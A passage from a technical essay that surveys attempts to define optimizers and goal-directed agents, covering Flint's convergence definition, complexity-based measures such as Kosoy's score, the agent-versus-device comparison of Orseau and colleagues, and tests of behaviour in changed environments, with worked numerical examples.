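Daniel C describes three ways for an agent to make part of the world converge without breaking these laws. It can release waste heat, record the starting state in its own memory, or use information it already has. As an example of the third, suppose we don't know which of 256 positions a ball is in, but a robot's memory contains a copy of the position. The ball and the memory each have 8 bits of uncertainty, but together they have only 8, because they match. If the robot uses the copy to move the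 ball to the bottom, the ball's uncertainty falls to 0, the memory's stays at 8, and the total stays at 8.

The same reasoning applies to a variation suggested by a reader of Flint's post, a bottle cap that lets water molecules in but never out. In a sealed room, all the water molecules would eventually end up in the bottle, and the capped bottle would be an optimizing system. But this cap would have to work like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. A passive valve couldn't do this, because the cap would need a memory to fill or somewhere to release heat.

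Thermodynamics doesn't distinguish optimizers from marbles, though, because a marble also converges by releasing heat. The Game of Life avoids the problem only because its rule isn't reversible. An empty board and a board with one live cell both become an empty board, so you can't tell from the result which one it started as.

Convergence is also temporary. The builders' chamber would eventually run out of power, and the house would decay. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring convergence only up to some time T. *Defining optimization* likewise suggests that optimization may be temporary in *ergodic* systems, whose states eventually spread over the whole state space. The choice of T can change whether a system counts as an optimizer. For example, the satellite has no target over a day, but it may converge on wreckage over a century.

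### Solvers that answer in one step

Flint's definition can also be too narrow. For example, a program might minimize (x − 3)² by algebra. It works out the slope, 2(x − 3), sets it equal to zero, and outputs x = 3. We would normally call this optimization, but the program doesn't approach the answer gradually, and if someone changes a number halfway through the calculation, the answer may come out wrong.

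One reader's biggest objection to Flint's definition was this kind of solver, since the problem of finding the lowest point of a function doesn't involve time. Flint replied that most methods used in practice are iterative, improving an estimate step by step. But some aren't, such as Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, and an error in the middle of it doesn't go away. Flint conceded that the definition departs from common usage here and said the aim was to understand processes that keep pushing the world toward a target despite disturbances.

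Rosenblueth and colleagues had already discussed a similar case, in which a snake strikes at a frog so fast that the snake's eyes can't guide the movement once it has begun. They classified the strike as purposeful behavior without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback.

Another reader tried to include the algebraic solver by treating the memory cell that receives the answer as the state. If the cell holds 8 bits, it can start with any of 256 values and always ends with 3, so the solver scores 8 bits. But a program that writes 3 without calculating anything also scores 8 bits, and so does any other program with a fixed output.

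We could require the program to recover if someone overwrites the cell afterward. Both programs then fail, because neither writes the answer again. If we run each of them in a loop, both pass. The solver differs from the program that always writes 3 only in what it would do with another function, and convergence to a single target doesn't test that. (It is closer to what Flint calls retargetability, whether a small change would give the system a new target.)

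This error matters to the engineer because a system that produces a complete plan in one step could be as dangerous as one that corrects its course along the way. Finding a process inside a network that does converge wouldn't be enough either. The reader who raised the objection pointed out that a program can solve subproblems iteratively and then combine the answers without iterating. The engineer might identify the target of each subproblem and still not know what the whole program is for.

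## Repair by requiring a minimum of complexity

Marbles, bottle caps and empty boards are all simple, so an obvious repair is to add a complexity requirement to any definition that counts them as optimizers. The requirement could apply to the system, the target it reaches, or the goal we attribute to it. Only the last option helps much, and it requires the goal to be short.

The usual measure in all three cases is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x.

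### The complexity of the system

If a system must take at least a certain number of bits to describe before it counts as an optimizer, any minimum low enough to include the square-root program also includes rocks. The program's loop fits in about 30 characters of Python, or 240 bits. A one-kilogram piece of quartz at room temperature has an entropy of about 690 joules per kelvin, so specifying the exact state of its atoms takes about 7 × 10²⁵ bits.

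We could describe the rock more coarsely, as a hard lump of a certain size. But then we have to decide how much detail to use for each system, and we would probably describe the systems we already consider optimizers in more detail. Coarse descriptions also don't exclude the liver, which is complex at almost any level of detail.

The requirement doesn't help Filan's engineer either. A network whose weights are set by coin tosses will take at least as many bits to describe as a trained controller of the same size, but will do nothing useful.

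### The complexity of the target

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar consider complexity as one way to measure the size of a target set. They suggest either Kolmogorov complexity or Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

The definition is meant to treat smaller targets as more restrictive, but a target's complexity doesn't measure its size. For example, a region of 64 cells has 2⁶⁴ possible boards. The target "any board" takes only a few bits to describe but restricts nothing. The target "the empty board" is just as short and contains a single board. A particular random scatter of cells is also a single board, but takes about 64 bits to describe.

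Requiring the target to have a minimum complexity would exclude the empty board, a room at 20 degrees, and a number whose square is 2, but it would admit a pile of debris that happens to stay as it is. Setting a maximum instead would admit the first three and exclude the debris.

*Goals and short descriptions* favors a maximum complexity, and treats a goal that is short relative to the size of the environment as a sign of goal-directedness. Its example is an agent trained in a maze where every square except the exit carries the same small penalty. Describing the reward only requires a procedure for recognizing the exit, which also works in a larger maze. With four possible moves, a list of the best move in each square would take 200 bits for 100 squares and 20,000 bits for 10,000.

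But we can attribute the same short goal to an agent that wanders at random, so we also have to consider how well the agent achieves it. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* treats the goal's length and the agent's performance as separate factors. It uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a goal mainly to compare goals that are close on the other factors, such as how widely the system reaches them. The alternative is to combine the goal's length and the agent's performance in one score.

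### Charging the goal for its length

Suppose a robot in a maze makes ten moves and has four options each time. Each move takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole sequence takes 20 bits. The after-the-fact goal "make exactly these ten moves" also takes 20 bits, so attributing it to the robot doesn't shorten the description of what the robot did.

Suppose the maze has four named exits, and the robot's sequence is the only one that leads to exit C. Picking one of four exits takes 2 bits, and anyone with a map can work out all ten moves from "reach exit C", so this goal saves 18 bits. If each of the other exits also has only one route, a robot that moves at random has about a 4 in a million chance of saving that much.

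Every behavior still maximizes some goal, but for most behaviors the description of that goal is as long as the description of the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues note that Orseau and colleagues also treat goals with longer descriptions as less probable. But Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a mechanical description of the same behavior.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has turned this idea into a general measure. *PreDCA*, a summary of her alignment proposal, gives a version that is easy to apply to the robot. For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

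−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π on U) − K(U).

The first term is Yudkowsky's optimization power, but it compares policies instead of outcomes. The second term is the penalty for the goal. We calculate the score for every U and keep the highest. Only one sequence in 2²⁰ reaches exit C, so the robot scores 20 − 2 = 18 bits.

The robot can get a positive score without reaching the exit. If it stops one square short, and 16 sequences end at least that close, it scores 16 − 2 = 14 bits. A constant goal gives a negative score, because the first term is 0 and the goal still takes some bits to state.

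The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong. A reader of *PreDCA* noticed that it was backwards, and the author traced the mistake to Kosoy's use of loss functions, for which lower is better. The formula is now correct, but the sentence explaining it still describes the probability that a random policy does *worse*. If the formula used that probability, the first term would be almost zero for the perfect robot.

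We also have to define a random policy. Suppose a rock has four options at every step, one of which is staying put, and a random policy picks each option with equal probability. The chance of staying put for a million steps is 1 in 4^1,000,000, so the first term is two million bits. The goal "always stay put" might take 20 bits to describe, so the rock gets an enormous score.

A reader of *PreDCA* illustrated this problem with their own brain. If they perform more actions than it takes bits to specify their brain, the formula will assign them the goal of acting exactly like a copy of that brain. Someone replied that the problem arises even without this assumption, because specifying one more action adds 1 to K(U) and divides the probability by the number of options N. But picking one of N options takes log₂ N bits, so when a goal lists patternless actions one by one, the added complexity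 cancels the gain from the lower probability. The problem comes from long behavior that has a short description, like the rock's.

The solution is to generate random policies by running random programs, which makes policies with short programs more likely. A 20-bit program has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁰. If "always stay put" has such a program, the rock's first term falls from two million bits to about 20, and the bits subtracted for the goal cancel it.

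Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, slightly prefers a version that replaces the probability with the length of a program:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

π′ ranges over all policies with expected utility at least as high as π's, so the first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π. M is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. It determines the beliefs we attribute to the system, because the expected utility is an average over all computable environments, weighted toward those with short programs on M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the machine together. Including M in this term prevents us from encoding the behavior in strange beliefs, as McGregor and colleagues do with their "doom" environment.

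A policy π can't score much more than its own description length, because π itself is one of the policies that do at least as well as π. Kosoy therefore interprets g as roughly "how many of the bits needed to describe" a policy contribute to its agency. A goal that only rewards following π takes about as many bits to describe as π, so it gives a score of about 0 or less. By contrast, AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run, has an infinite score because no program does as well as AIXI at AIXI's goal.

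A high score therefore requires a long description, so requiring a minimum complexity of the system is partly right. But a long description isn't enough, because most policies have one and Kosoy expects most of them to have little agency. She conjectures that if a program generates policies from coin tosses, their average score can't be much higher than the program's length.

### Utility as description length

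Kosoy's link between goals and description length is easy to confuse with another one. Maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected length of a description of the world under the right code.

An efficient code gives short words to probable outcomes, using −log₂ q bits for an outcome of probability q. Given a utility function u over finitely many outcomes, we can set

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

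where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The code word for x then has log₂ Z − u(x) bits. For example, if four outcomes have utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0, then Z = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code words have 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit.

For every utility function, we can choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to states with higher utility, so defining optimization as shortening the world's description doesn't exclude any of the unwanted cases. For example, if the code has a short word for "water in the bottle", a bottle cap keeps the world in a state with a short description.

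The description length should also include the bits needed to specify the code. For the machine that printed 101, we could choose a code that gives 101 a one-bit codeword. But specifying which of the eight sequences gets that codeword takes 3 bits, for a total of 4, while writing 101 directly takes 3.

### Running the cases

Kosoy's measure gives the rock, the bottle cap and the empty board scores of about 0, if we treat each as having a policy. Each always does the same thing, so a very short program performs just as well. The number of atoms in the rock no longer matters, because the measure depends only on what the rock does.

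The thermostat is too small for the measure to be informative. In the earlier example with three temperatures and eight policies, two policies do as well as possible at making the room OK. With the eight policies weighted equally, that counts as log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Picking one of the three temperatures takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the thermostat scores the difference, about 0.4 bits. A switch stuck off gets the same score for the goal of making the room cold.

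The square-root program should count as an optimizer but scores close to 0, because a program that just writes 1.41421 is very short and does about as well. This counts against the measure as a definition of optimizers in general, though it may not trouble Kosoy, who is concerned with systems that build sophisticated models of the world and plan with them.

A reader of Kosoy's article raised the more serious objection that some very capable optimizers also have short descriptions. A program that tries every possible plan and picks the best needs only the goal, a general search procedure and a limit on how long to search, so its description is very short once the length of the goal is subtracted.

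The objection also applies to systems that don't search. AlphaGo's policy network has many weights, but a short program that searched the whole game of go would play at least as well, if we ignore how long it would take. Since g depends on the shortest such program, the network scores almost nothing for winning at go. Even the robot in the maze loses most of its 18 bits if a short program can search the map for exit C.

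Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this, and that she expects the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would also count computation, for example by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, as in Levin complexity. Searching a million sequences takes at least 2²⁰ steps, which adds 20 bits, so the search program no longer has a lower total than a program that writes out the ten moves. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so examining each of them once would add about 566 bits to a program's total. The network could then score several hundred bits. The square-root program still scores close to 0, because its calculation is quick.

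The liver's score depends on what we take as given. We took the robot's map as given. If we do the same with the rest of the body, the liver scores high for the short goal of raising its owner's bank balance, because very few policies for a liver would keep the owner alive and earning. If we instead count a description of the body against the score, that penalty may well exceed anything the liver could gain.

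### Choosing between goals

A penalty for length also affects which goal we attribute to a system. In *PreDCA*, a goal's probability is proportional to 2^−K(U) divided by the probability that a random policy does at least as well. Each extra bit in the goal's description halves the goal's probability unless the system's behavior fits the longer goal better.

Treating simpler goals as more probable can favor the wrong goal. One reader compared happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals with the happiness people would want if they were much wiser, which wouldn't include having their brains kept in vats. An average person's behavior promotes both about equally well, but the chemical version is probably simpler. If its description is 10 bits shorter, it is rated 1,024 times as probable.

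Even a perfect score doesn't identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions for which the same policy is ideal must be essentially equivalent. A reader asked what happens if we slightly change the utility of a state the policy never reaches, for example by giving a strange position in Go a utility of −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because a policy remains ideal if we lower the utility of everything that follows an action it never takes.

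### Language, computability and thresholds

Description length depends on the language. Suppose we use equally likely moves as the baseline and invent a language in which one bit means "make exactly these ten moves". The ten moves take 20 bits under the baseline, so any robot that makes them scores 20 − 1 = 19 bits. If we also use the invented language to measure policies, the robot no longer gets this high score, because the ten moves now have a very short description.

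The choice of language still has other effects, because the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose languages can differ in length by up to the length of a program that translates between them, which may be thousands of bits. That makes the thermostat's 0.4 bits meaningless. It also limits what we can learn from small patterns in the Game of Life, such as a glider, which fits in a three-by-three square and takes only 9 bits to write out cell by cell.

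The usual reply is that this difference has a fixed limit, however long the policy is, so it matters little for a policy millions of bits long. Kosoy points out that this limit holds for g but not for an earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. She expects the goal we infer to be reasonably stable for strongly agentic policies but not for a rock, which has no natural goal. This is a good reply for large systems, but for small ones the best we can do is choose an ordinary language before looking at the cases and ignore small differences in score.

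Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. We can show that a short description exists by writing it down, but we usually can't show that no shorter one exists. For example, a million digits of π look random, though a short program prints them all. Similarly, a controller may seem to score highly only because nobody has found the short rule that performs as well. A reader of *PreDCA* asked how anyone could implement such a measure on a physical computer, and was told that an AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses about it.

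An engineer could estimate the simpler version of the score by sampling random policies. But confirming a score of 20 bits, which means that only one policy in 2²⁰ does as well, takes a few million samples, and confirming a score of 60 bits would take more than 10¹⁸.

Finally, someone has to choose a threshold score. We can avoid this by only ranking systems, but some applications need a definite answer. In Kosoy's alignment proposal, an AI has to find the agent whose goals it should serve, perhaps by starting up in a room with its user. Kosoy warns that if the threshold is wrong or the room contains another agent, we risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", the film in which a scientist tests a teleporter on himself without noticing an insect inside with him.

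## Repair by comparing goal-based and mechanical descriptions

A goal-based description of a system can be short and still add nothing to a mechanical one. For example, "it wants to stay put" is a short description of a rock, but "it never moves" predicts the rock's behavior just as well without mentioning a goal. So we can compare two descriptions of the same behavior, one that names a goal and one that gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. A system counts as an agent to the extent that the goal predicts its behavior more simply than the rule does.

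Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a formula, starting from Dennett's intentional and physical stances. They call a system a "device" when they describe it mechanically. We can describe any system as an agent or as a device, so the formula gives the probability that a system is an agent instead of a yes or no. They call this probability subjective because it depends on what the observer knows beforehand.

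### Two weighted mixtures

We usually don't know which rule a device would be following, so we average over many rules. Let x be the inputs a system has received and y the outputs it has produced. Each device d gives some probability d(y | x) to those outputs, and the device mixture is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x),

where the weights w_d add up to 1 and represent how plausible each rule is before we see any behavior.

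The goal mixture is built the same way, but each goal first has to yield predictions. For each goal u, we work out the best actions in the system's environment. We then suppose that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so that an agent can make mistakes. Since we don't know ε either, we average over all values from 0 to 1. This gives a probability π_u(y | x) for each goal, and

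M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x).

If "agent" and "device" are equally plausible at the start, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose a system makes T moves with four options each time, exactly one of which is best for goal u, and it picks the best one k times. The average over ε then works out to

π_u = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, k) · 3^(T−k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. A system that makes 24 perfect moves gets 1/25. With four equally weighted goals, the goal mixture gives its moves a probability of about 1/100, compared with 1 in 4²⁴ for guessing each move at random.

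Orseau and colleagues report these probabilities as negative natural logarithms, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The perfect system scores ln 100, or 4.6, and guessing scores 24 ln 4, or 33.3. Three mistakes raise the system's score to 15.5, which is still far better than guessing. Dividing a score by 0.69 converts it to bits.

### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The experimenter chooses the triangle's path, and the program calculates how well each mixture predicts it.

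A device's input is its last move and the kind of cell directly ahead, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 contexts. A deterministic rule assigns one of four moves to each context, which gives 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion. The mixture also includes devices that choose moves at random, with fixed probabilities in each context. There are only four goals, one for each balloon, and the agents plan their routes on the full map.

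In each context, the device mixture starts by giving the four moves equal probability. If a system makes the same move on all n visits to a context, the mixture assigns those moves a probability of 6 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)]. For example, a system that circles a block of four empty cells for 24 steps visits four contexts six times each. Each context adds ln 84, or about 4.4, and the total is 17.7, close to the 18.01 for 25 steps in the first row below.

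| What the system does | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changes its target partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

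The gap between the two scores can be converted into a probability. For the system that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the device score is 6.85 higher than the agent score. Since e^−6.85 is about 0.001, the system's moves are about a thousandth as probable under the devices as under the goals. With equal priors, the probability that the system is a device is about 0.1%.

The slow route shows that the method can recognize an incompetent agent. The system takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs, but the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a system that simply reacted to the cell ahead would be unlikely to get there.

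The wall-follower is also instructive. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say that this system wants to avoid walls. But "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts its moves very well, and no balloon does. (The experiment doesn't quite test the tempting description, since avoiding walls isn't among the four goals.)

The system that changes its target is classified with near certainty as either an agent or a device, depending on which kinds of agent we include. People often switch goals partway through a task, so for this path Orseau and colleagues used a mixture in which the goal can change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The agent description then wins by 34.18. If the goal has to stay fixed, the agent score rises to 92.14 and the device description wins by 27.65.

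The formula can also give a high probability to a description that predicts worse than chance. When movement is random, guessing every move at random scores 100 ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The formula still gives the device a probability of 92%, because it allows only two possibilities. If we add pure chance as a third possibility with the same prior, chance gets 95%. So it is worth checking both scores against chance before trusting the probability.

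### The stone, the thermostat and the go network

Orseau and colleagues judged that a falling stone is a device, that AlphaGo's policy network is better described as an agent, and that a thermostat is on the borderline, but they didn't calculate anything to reach these verdicts.

In the earlier example, the thermostat's room can be cold, OK or warm, so there are eight possible rules for when to heat. With equal weights, the device mixture gives the thermostat's rule a probability of 1/8. Suppose the three possible goals are that the room be cold, OK or warm one step later, and that agents always act optimally and break ties at random. The "OK" goal has a weight of 1/3. It predicts what the thermostat does in a cold or warm room, but when the room is already OK, both actions are equally good. The goal mixture therefore gives the thermostat's behavior a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the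 probability that the thermostat is an agent is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/8), or 57%.

The thermostat's 57% is as close to the borderline as Orseau and colleagues suggest, but a switch stuck off also gets 57% if its goal is taken to be a cold room. One more observation can also reverse the verdict. If we see the room at OK a second time and the thermostat does the same thing again, the goal mixture's probability halves while the device mixture's stays the same, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent drops to 40%.

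The formula gives exactly 50% for a stone that can only lie still. Both mixtures predict its only possible output with certainty, so the result equals the prior.

### Choosing the devices and goals

In the gridworld, both mixtures were chosen by hand. The devices receive only one cell and one move as input, while the agents plan with a complete map, so part of the agents' advantage may come from the map. For example, a device whose input included the direction of the magenta balloon could follow a very simple rule to reach it across an open room.

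To avoid such choices, we could include every device that a computer can run and give a device with an ℓ-bit program a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is a version of the *Solomonoff prior*. But some of these programs consist of a goal plus an interpreter that can take any goal, plan how to achieve it, and output the resulting actions. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the agent description can never beat the device description by more than about 500 bits, however long we watch.

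An advantage of 500 bits would still be overwhelming evidence. The limit is a problem because it is the same for every system and depends on the programming language. The argument about AlphaGo's network also changes. A mechanical description no longer has to include the weights, because "run the planner with the goal of winning at go" now counts as one.

Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a *speed prior*, which also penalizes programs for running slowly. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines one version, in which a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^−ℓ / t. Running for a billion steps lowers a program's weight as much as adding about 30 bits to its length. Planning is slow, so the interpreter now incurs a large penalty.

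Now the opposite problem appears, because the complexity of an agent description doesn't include the planning. Orseau and colleagues warn that if we can represent any device as an agent, everything may look like an agent. Such a representation is possible if we choose a goal after the fact to match the device's behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that in any reasonable language, such a goal takes only a few bits more to describe than the deterministic policy it is chosen to match.

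Suppose a device has a 100-bit program that runs for a billion steps, and the after-the-fact goal takes 10 bits more.

| Prior | Device | After-the-fact goal | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100 bits | 110 bits | Device |
| Speed prior for devices only | 130 bits | 110 bits | Agent |
| The same, with the goal's length doubled | 130 bits | 220 bits | Device |

The last row uses the correction that Orseau and colleagues suggest, which gives a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. It works here, but it also penalizes real goals that are complicated. If a person's goal takes 150 bits to describe and the best mechanical description of their behavior takes 250, the person should count as an agent. But the correction counts the goal as 300 bits, so it classifies the person as a device.

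We could instead penalize both descriptions for running slowly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that after-the-fact goals survive this penalty too, if planners can read the program that computes the reward. A planner can recognize a reward of this special form and run the policy inside it, which takes hardly any extra time. The device and its imitation then get nearly the same score again. That is acceptable as long as the device stays slightly ahead, but a margin of a few bits could disappear if we wrote the descriptions in another language.

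None of these priors is practical. The Solomonoff prior is impossible to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that their speed prior takes more than polynomial time to compute, so it quickly becomes infeasible for longer sequences. Anyone who applies the method has to choose a limited set of devices, as Orseau and colleagues did.

### Comparing with chance instead

MacDermott and colleagues call Orseau and colleagues' paper the work most closely related to their own, but they compare the goal with pure chance instead of a mixture of devices. This avoids having to choose devices, but it also removes the mechanical explanation that the goal-based explanation was supposed to outperform. In the gridworld, the circling system's agent score is 19.47 worse than its device score but only 2.82 worse than chance. If chance were the only alternative, the probability that the circling system is an agent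 would rise from about 3 in a billion to almost 6%.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, make a similar substitution to get a measure that is easier to compute. They generate one set of policies by picking policies at random, and another by picking reward functions at random and finding a policy that is optimal or nearly so for each. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

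G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

The researchers can't calculate these probabilities directly, so they train a classifier to tell which set a policy came from. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a random reward, then G = 0.9/0.1 = 9. One variant rewards only some of the possible moves, as a rough way of favoring simple goals.

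Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, in which a policy could always choose to stay where it was. The classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put. Policies that moved on and could reach more states looked more goal-directed. A rock that stays put would presumably score low, as it should. But a policy that runs in circles might not, because the comparison doesn't favor simple mechanical rules as explanations. Xu and Rivera think Orseau and colleagues' mixture of devices is more elegant than their own random policies.

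### Small choices and lucky fits

Kenton and colleagues, who define agents by whether they would adapt if their actions had different effects, raise two objections to the compression approach. The first is that it can't recognize an agent in a very simple setting. Suppose a mouse chooses once between left and right, and the cheese is on the right. "It goes right" takes one bit to state. If the only other possible goal is to avoid the cheese, "it wants the cheese" also takes one bit, so the goal-based description is no shorter.

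Moving the cheese helps, because if it can be in any of 24 places in a maze, a rule has to specify a route to each, while the goal stays the same. Watching the mouse make the same choice a hundred times doesn't help much, because "it always goes right" is still a very short rule. The objection is therefore less serious for an engineer who can test a controller in many environments, but a low score in a simple environment is still little evidence that a system has no goal.

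Their second objection is that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may count something, such as the rock in the pipe, as an agent because its behavior happens to be optimal. The gridworld formulas do misclassify the rock if we treat staying put as one of four possible moves and keeping the pipe blocked as one of four possible goals. Suppose the rock stays put for 100 steps.

- The device mixture has to allow for all four moves, so it gives the rock's behavior a probability of 6 / (101 × 102 × 103), or about 1 in 177,000.
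- The goal mixture gives it a probability of 1/4 × 1/101, or 1 in 404.

The rock therefore has a 99.8% probability of being an agent. A prior that favors short programs would fix this case, as it does in Kosoy's measure, so the rock example by itself is an objection only to the particular mixtures.

A system with a long mechanical description that fits a goal by chance would be a harder case, but such systems are rare. If a goal saves 20 bits compared with guessing, a random system has about a one in a million chance of fitting it that well. This estimate assumes that we chose the goal before looking at the system. If we compare a rock with a million different pipes, we can expect to find one that the rock fits.

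It also covers only accidental cases. Describing a key with six cuts, each at one of ten depths, takes about 20 bits if we list the depth of each cut. If we already have a description of the lock, describing the key as "it opens this lock" takes far fewer. Treating the depths as outputs stretches the method somewhat, but the key would then count as an agent, which is the same problem as with the bottle cap. If we take the rest of the body as given, the liver would also count as an agent, and it scores high on Kosoy's measure under the same assumption.

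### Optimizers with predictable flaws

The comparison can also exclude optimizers with complicated but predictable flaws, as Filan feared in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. A comment on that post mentions UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm for choosing among options such as slot machines with unknown payouts. UCB adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for machines it has tried less often, and plays the machine with the highest total. Someone can understand this algorithm completely, and it still seems to be optimizing.

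Suppose such an algorithm has a 1,000-bit program, its goal takes 20 bits to state, and it picks the best of four machines 95% of the time. The program predicts every choice exactly, so the mechanical description stays at 1,000 bits. The goal description starts at 20 bits but grows by about 0.37 bits per play on average, because it doesn't fully predict the choices. After roughly 2,700 plays, the mechanical description is shorter, so the algorithm stops looking like an agent and starts looking like a device, although its behavior hasn't changed.

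We could try to fix this by attributing the agent's flaws to a particular way of planning instead of random mistakes. But a precise description of how UCB plans is about as long as UCB's program, so the goal-based description loses its advantage over the mechanical one. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that once the planner can vary, any policy is compatible with any reward. Preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out even the opposite reward. We can describe a chess program as playing to win, or as playing to lose and always choosing the worst moves for losing, and the two descriptions are nearly the same length.

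Large networks are less affected. A controller with ten million weights of 8 bits each takes 80 million bits to list. At 0.37 bits per move, it would have to make more than 200 million moves before the list became the shorter description. However, this assumes that the engineer ignores their knowledge of the weights. Orseau and colleagues allow priors that depend on the observer's background knowledge, and an engineer who has the weights could reasonably give half the device mixture's prior probability to the rule those weights define. The device description then takes just one bit, and almost any controller counts as a device, including one that seeks red objects.

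The square-root program has no such protection, because its rule is so short. From x = 1, the best move toward its goal would be to jump to 1.41421, but the program moves to 1.004. Only its rule predicts these small steps, so the comparison classifies the program as a device when it should count as an optimizer.

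## Repair by testing how the system would act in changed circumstances

Two systems that have behaved identically so far can still differ in how they would respond to a change. A rock that blocks a pipe and a plumber who plugs it with a rag may have reduced the flow equally. If the pipe were wider, the plumber would use a bigger rag, while the rock would let water past.

We can test for such differences in three ways. We can put the system in many environments and count how often it reaches its goal. We can change the effects of its actions and see whether it acts differently. Or we can make a small change to the system itself and see whether it reaches another goal equally well. A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature in most weather, and turning its dial gives it a new target, but it doesn't adapt if the heater starts cooling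 the room.

### Success in many environments

In reply to Filan, someone imagined a superintelligent bottle cap dedicated to staying on its bottle, with manufacturing arms to help it. No human could expect to get it off. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. On this view, only the superintelligent cap is an optimizer, because it succeeds even against determined opposition.

Someone else asked how to count the circumstances, since boulders outperform people at some tasks in most situations likely to occur. For example, a boulder is better than a person at staying in one place for a year.

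The ordinary cap can get almost any score, depending on how we count circumstances. Suppose it stays on if the bottle stands on a shelf or falls over, and comes off if someone twists it or uses pliers. If these four circumstances count equally, the cap scores 50%. If we replace the pliers with 97 tools that each remove the cap, it stays on in two circumstances out of 100 and scores 2%. If we weight circumstances by how often they occur, and someone opens the bottle on one day in 500, the cap scores 99.8%. The superintelligent cap scores 100% each time, but its lead ranges from 0.2 to 98 percentage points.

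Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed weights that don't depend on what usually happens. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the policy π collects there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight. Each environment sets its own rewards, so the measure covers how well a system pursues whatever goals it is given, rather than one particular goal.

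These weights favor very simple environments. Suppose an environment that rewards staying still takes 20 bits to describe, and one that rewards winning at go takes 500. A rock gets the full reward for staying still, which adds 2⁻²⁰ to its score, while a perfect go network gets 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ for go. If the network got no reward in any other environment, the rock's score would be higher by a factor of 2⁴⁸⁰. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure general intelligence, so it makes sense that a system that only plays go scores low. But this ranking is a problem for anyone who uses the measure to define optimizers.

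The choice of programming language can make this worse. Suppose we invent a language with a one-bit program for an environment that rewards the system until it moves, and never again after that. This environment has a weight of 1/2. In the usual version of the measure, the weights add up to at most 1, so the rock scores at least 1/2, and anything that moves at the first step scores at most 1/2.

In practice, researchers test systems in a limited collection of environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which an AI has to work out both the rules and the goal of each unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. A rock has no advantage in such a test, because staying still completes nothing, but the results apply only to environments like those in the collection.

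Even if the list of environments is sensible, a system can succeed in most of them without reacting to anything. If we weld a thick steel lid to the bottle, almost nobody will be able to remove it. The lid is much sturdier than the plastic cap, but it is no more of an optimizer.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The steel lid and the rock in the pipe both fail this test.

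Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of going right is

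0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

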